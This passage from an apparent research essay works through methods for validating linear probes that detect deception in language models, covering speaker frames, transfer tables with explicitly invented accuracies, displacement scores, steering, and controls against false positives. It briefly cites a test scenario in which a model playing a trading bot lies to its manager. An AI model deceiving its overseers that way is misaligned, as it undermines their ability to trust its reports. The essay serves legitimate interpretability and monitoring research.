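Other problems are harder to fix. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses a well-known insider-trading scenario in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha. When Alpha lies to its manager, the model may be playing a role. In other tests, a model that seems to deceive may be trying to follow instructions. The sellers' transcripts avoid this only by testing whether the model represents deception in a conversation it reads, which is a narrower question. Von Klinski and colleagues raise a similar objection to Sturgeon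 and colleagues' experiment, where false claims appeared in the user's message and the model might never have made them itself. A researcher can add lies that the model produced, but only on the Assistant's turns, because the model doesn't write the user's turns.

### The transfer table

The researcher now trains four probes, one for each combination of whose deception the probe detects and whose turns it reads, and tests each probe on new texts from all four combinations. The table shows results for the probe trained to detect the Assistant's deception on the Assistant's turns. The accuracies are invented for a case where each party lies half the time, independently of the other.

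| What the model encodes | Assistant's deception, Assistant's turn (as in training) | Assistant's deception, user's turn | User's deception, user's turn | User's deception, Assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absolute code | 96% | 96% | 50% | 50% |
| relative code | 96% | 50% | 96% | 50% |
| both codes | 96% | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| a separate direction for each combination | 96% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
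| only that somebody is lying | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

If the model has both codes, the probe gives weight to each. On the user's turns, the absolute part still tracks whether the Assistant is lying, while the relative part tracks whether the user is. The probe is therefore usually right when both are lying or both are honest, and its accuracy is near chance when only one is lying. A code for order of mention would also produce the last row of the table, for the same reason that it blurs a probe for anger. To distinguish this code from one that doesn't specify a person, the researcher would train a separate probe for each order of mention.

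The 50s in the first two rows depend on the assumption of independence. If exactly one party lied in every transcript, each 50 would become a 4, because a probe that follows one party would be wrong about the other. An inverted score can therefore come from the data rather than the model's frame. Research on brain recordings gives another reason for caution. *Shared neural codes of recognition memory* reports that classifiers trained at one moment and tested at another often score significantly below chance, for reasons that nobody yet understands.

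Scores such as 73 per cent are hard to interpret too. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, trained classifiers on brain scans to identify where a striped pattern appeared on a screen. They used one orientation of the stripes for training and others for testing. The classifiers transferred, which researchers usually take to mean that the code for position is much the same at every orientation. Earlier research on this part of the visual cortex had shown that it is not. Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend a second test, of whether performance drops in the new condition:

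| | No significant drop | Significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| **Transfer above chance** | the code is probably largely shared | inconclusive |
| **Transfer at chance** | inconclusive | the code is probably largely separate |

A result of 73 beside a 96 falls in the top-right cell, which is inconclusive. Brain scans have this problem partly because each measurement pools many neurons, which can make separate codes look shared. Reading single activations from a language model avoids this, but averaging them over a whole turn could bring the problem back.

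The table should also report AUROC, because a probe can rank texts correctly while its threshold is wrong for a new combination. In *The Geometry of Lies*, one probe ranked the lies in a dataset well but flagged none of them at the study's threshold. The angle between two probes' directions is a quicker but rough guide to transfer. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, the similarity of two probes correlated at 0.59 with how well they worked on each other's tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares ordinary cosine similarity with a version that accounts for how the activations vary.

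Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied similar measures from neuroscience to a game with nonsense words. The correct response to a word such as "baf" was "left" in one context and "right" in the other, and the context switched without warning. Two contexts, two responses and two possible rewards make eight conditions, which one can divide into two groups of four in 35 ways. Zeng and Wang scored all 35 on three measures:

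- how well a linear classifier separates the groups
- how well it still does so in conditions left out of its training
- how nearly parallel the separating directions are across conditions

In some sessions, the models inferred the new context from a single error and got about 80 per cent of the next responses right. In those sessions, their activations had a more orderly structure that resembled recordings from the human hippocampus.

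The two sellers also produce eight conditions, which differ in whether the Assistant is lying, whether the user is lying, and whose turn it is. The 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four include the labels for both frames, along with many divisions that have no simple meaning. A researcher can score all 35 and check whether a favoured label stands out from the divisions with no simple meaning.

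### A displacement score for models

Yang and Gu divided the shift in a neuron's tuning curve by the change in eye position. The equivalent for a probe is how far its reading moves to the new speaker when the turn changes. Take the probe from the transfer table, apply it on the user's turns, and fit

reading = constant + w_A × (Assistant is lying) + w_U × (user is lying)

where each term in brackets is 1 or 0. Then

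displacement score = w_U ÷ (w_A + w_U)

The score is 1 if the reading moved entirely to the new speaker, as a relative code predicts, and 0 if it stayed with the Assistant. Suppose the average reading is 0.1 when nobody is lying, 0.3 when only the Assistant is, 0.7 when only the user is, and 0.9 when both are. Then w_A is 0.2, w_U is 0.6, and the score is 0.75.

The score is meaningless if both weights are close to zero, as they would be if each combination had its own direction. Their sum is therefore worth comparing with the probe's response to the Assistant's lies on the Assistant's own turns. If that response is also 0.8, the reading has moved without getting weaker. A negative weight can push the score below 0 or above 1. An intermediate score may also be an average of different frames, as it was for the neurons in Yang and Gu's frontal region, so the researcher should calculate the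 score separately for each layer and scenario.

### Editing the activations and adding a third seller

Steering should also have different effects depending on the frame. Suppose the researcher adds the direction while the model reads an honest user's turn. If the direction means "the current speaker is misleading the other", the Assistant should become suspicious and perhaps ask to see the report. If it means "the Assistant is misleading the user", the Assistant should treat its own earlier claim as false, for example by keeping up the lie or confessing.

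Even a successful edit can mislead, because the direction may belong to a related concept. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) separate four claims about the curves and spirals on which models arrange numbers: that the concept can be read from the activations, that the activations form a certain shape, that the shape belongs to this concept rather than a related one, and that the model's output depends on the shape. Steering changed the output about equally often whether the shape belonged to the concept or came from a related one. A change in behaviour after steering therefore doesn't show which concept the shape belongs to, and for the two sellers, the kind of change is more informative than its size.

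With only two parties, "the other speaker" is also "the previous speaker" and, on the Assistant's turns, "the user". Adding a third seller, Maria, separates these descriptions. If the probe from the transfer table reads a relative code, it should detect Maria's lies on her own turns, although she never appeared in the training data. When the user speaks just after the Assistant, the other-speaker probe might respond only to the Assistant's lies, only to Maria's, or to both. If it responds only to the party who spoke last, it is tracking the previous speaker.

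### Methods that assume less about the frame

Before building any of this, researchers can run a quick check by training a linear and a non-linear probe on the same labels, using both parties' turns. If the non-linear probe does much better, the labels may be missing a role variable. The gap does not identify that variable, and other kinds of non-linear encoding would also produce a gap.

An *encoding probe*, like Kutluozen and colleagues' reverse test, predicts the activations from the labels. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, developed it because scores from ordinary probes for different concepts are not comparable. In a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, but this doesn't show which one shapes the activations more. Shen and colleagues therefore predicted the activations from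 several sets of features by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They then removed one set at a time and measured the increase in

unexplained variance = 1 − R²

The two kinds of probe could give very different results. In the top layers of a model trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds, but removing the features for those sounds hardly affected how well the other probe predicted the activations.

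For the two sellers, the features would be the two relative labels, the two absolute ones, and whose turn it is. Removing labels one at a time would show nothing, because the number of liars is the same in either frame:

present speaker lying + other speaker lying = Assistant lying + user lying

Any three of these labels determine the fourth, so the researcher should compare the pairs instead. If the model has only a relative code, with separate directions of equal strength for the two speakers, the relative pair explains all the variance due to deception. The absolute pair still explains half, because it also determines the number of liars. If the model has both codes at equal strength, each pair explains three-quarters. These figures exclude noise and everything else in the activations.

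Shen and colleagues caution that a larger or richer set of features tends to appear to contribute more. This is less of a problem here because each pair has two yes-or-no labels. Their method shows only correlations, so it can't replace steering.

A more ambitious approach uses no labels. In 2023, Hänni and colleagues proposed generalising contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth using the relation between a statement and its negation. In their version, the researcher writes down relations a concept must satisfy, turns them into a quantity to minimise, and searches the activations for features that fit. Preferences, for example, should be transitive, so somebody who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

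The same idea could be used to search for a frame. Let f and g be the readings of two directions at the end of a turn, and let f′ and g′ be their readings at the end of the next. If f tracks a lasting fact about the present speaker and g the same fact about the other speaker, they should swap values when the turn changes, which makes

(f′ − g)² + (g′ − f)²

small. Two absolute directions would keep their values instead. Since the topic of the conversation would satisfy both conditions, the search must also require that f and g vary independently. Even then, it would find any lasting difference between speakers, such as one of them being angry. Hänni and colleagues recognised this kind of problem. The relations they wrote down for a model's utilities hold for the expected value of any quantity. They had not yet run any of the new experiments they proposed.

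Later work has mostly studied truth. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) looks for correct solutions to maths problems by adding two relations to negation: solutions that reach the same answer should be right or wrong together, and solutions that reach different answers should not both be right. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) instead uses logical relations to test probes. It trains them on simple statements and applies them to statements joined by "and" or "or", but counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. Neither study concerns a relation between two people. Bogdan and Lindsey's multi-slot probe is probably the more practical option for now, because it needs labels but not a choice of frame.

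### When the frame is not to blame

A wrong frame is only one reason for a probe to fail, and *PoolBench* provides some evidence that it is often not the right explanation. The benchmark tests probes for 17 concepts in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The five hardest were causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and the density of negation. If the labels had been in the wrong frame and the two halves had cancelled, small neural networks should have done much better than linear probes. They did slightly or considerably worse, by 0.008 to 0.18 in AUROC. (The study is inconsistent about legal formality and negation, which it also lists among concepts with exploitable non-linear structure.)

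*PoolBench* describes these scores as near chance, but four of the five averages are between 0.39 and 0.41, clearly below chance. This may be because each negative example for the hard concepts is the positive passage with the telltale words removed or replaced. If one version is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that recognises the passage will give the test version the wrong label. The sellers' transcripts carry the same risk, so all 32 versions of a scenario should go into the same set.

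The choice of tokens can also make a concept seem absent. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for conditional statements scored 0.42 on activations averaged over the whole passage and 0.75 on activations averaged over the last four tokens. Trying other tokens and layers takes less work than building new data for another frame.

The benchmark doesn't rule out frame problems for concepts that involve people. In two of the models, small networks beat linear probes by at least 0.03 on concepts including frustration, toxicity and deference. But the texts were not designed to vary who is speaking, so this advantage could have many other causes.

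### Guarding against false positives

The procedure makes it easier to detect a concept the model represents, but it also makes false positives more likely. Four frames, 48 layers and four token positions give 768 probes. If the model has no representation of deception, about 38 of them will still pass a test at the usual 5 per cent level. With 400 test texts, the best of 768 independent probes should score about 58 per cent by chance.

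*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Some of the activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews, and a probe achieved better than trivial accuracy. Correcting for the number of tests removes the simplest false positives. In harder cases, a probe scores well above chance but no better than it does on a random network, so a randomised copy of the model is a useful second baseline.

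Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the 768 tests are far from independent. The researcher can allow for this by shuffling the labels, repeating the entire search and recording the best score, many times over. The best score with the real labels should exceed nearly all of those from shuffled labels.

Shuffling doesn't reveal what else a probe might have learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this with random labels that follow a rule. They were testing probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They called the difference between the real score and the control score *selectivity*:

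| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| the same, with only ten hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are equally accurate, but the neural network can memorise far more. A non-linear probe that beats a linear one on the sellers' transcripts therefore needs its own control task. Selectivity has problems too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found its method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, even though other tests suggested the method learned little by itself. Random tags still depend on which word is present, and the model's activations contain that information.

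Control labels for frames should follow the confounding variable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a probe that might only detect how far the model has got in its written reasoning. One control gives every activation at the same position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. In the example of the two sellers, the combination of party, turn and goods takes the place of position. A probe that does well on the first control can recognise the combination. A probe that does no better than the second control hasn't learned anything about deception among examples with the same combination.

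All these controls use texts that the researcher designed, so a probe can pass them by learning quirks of the design. Tests on ordinary documents suggested that Sofroniew and colleagues' probe for lasting emotions might have done this. A deception probe should also be tested on ordinary documents, such as novels, negotiations and court transcripts. If it detects that the present speaker is misleading the other, it should respond to a swindler's lines but not to his victim's replies. A probe that responds to both may have learned only that the text is about a swindle.
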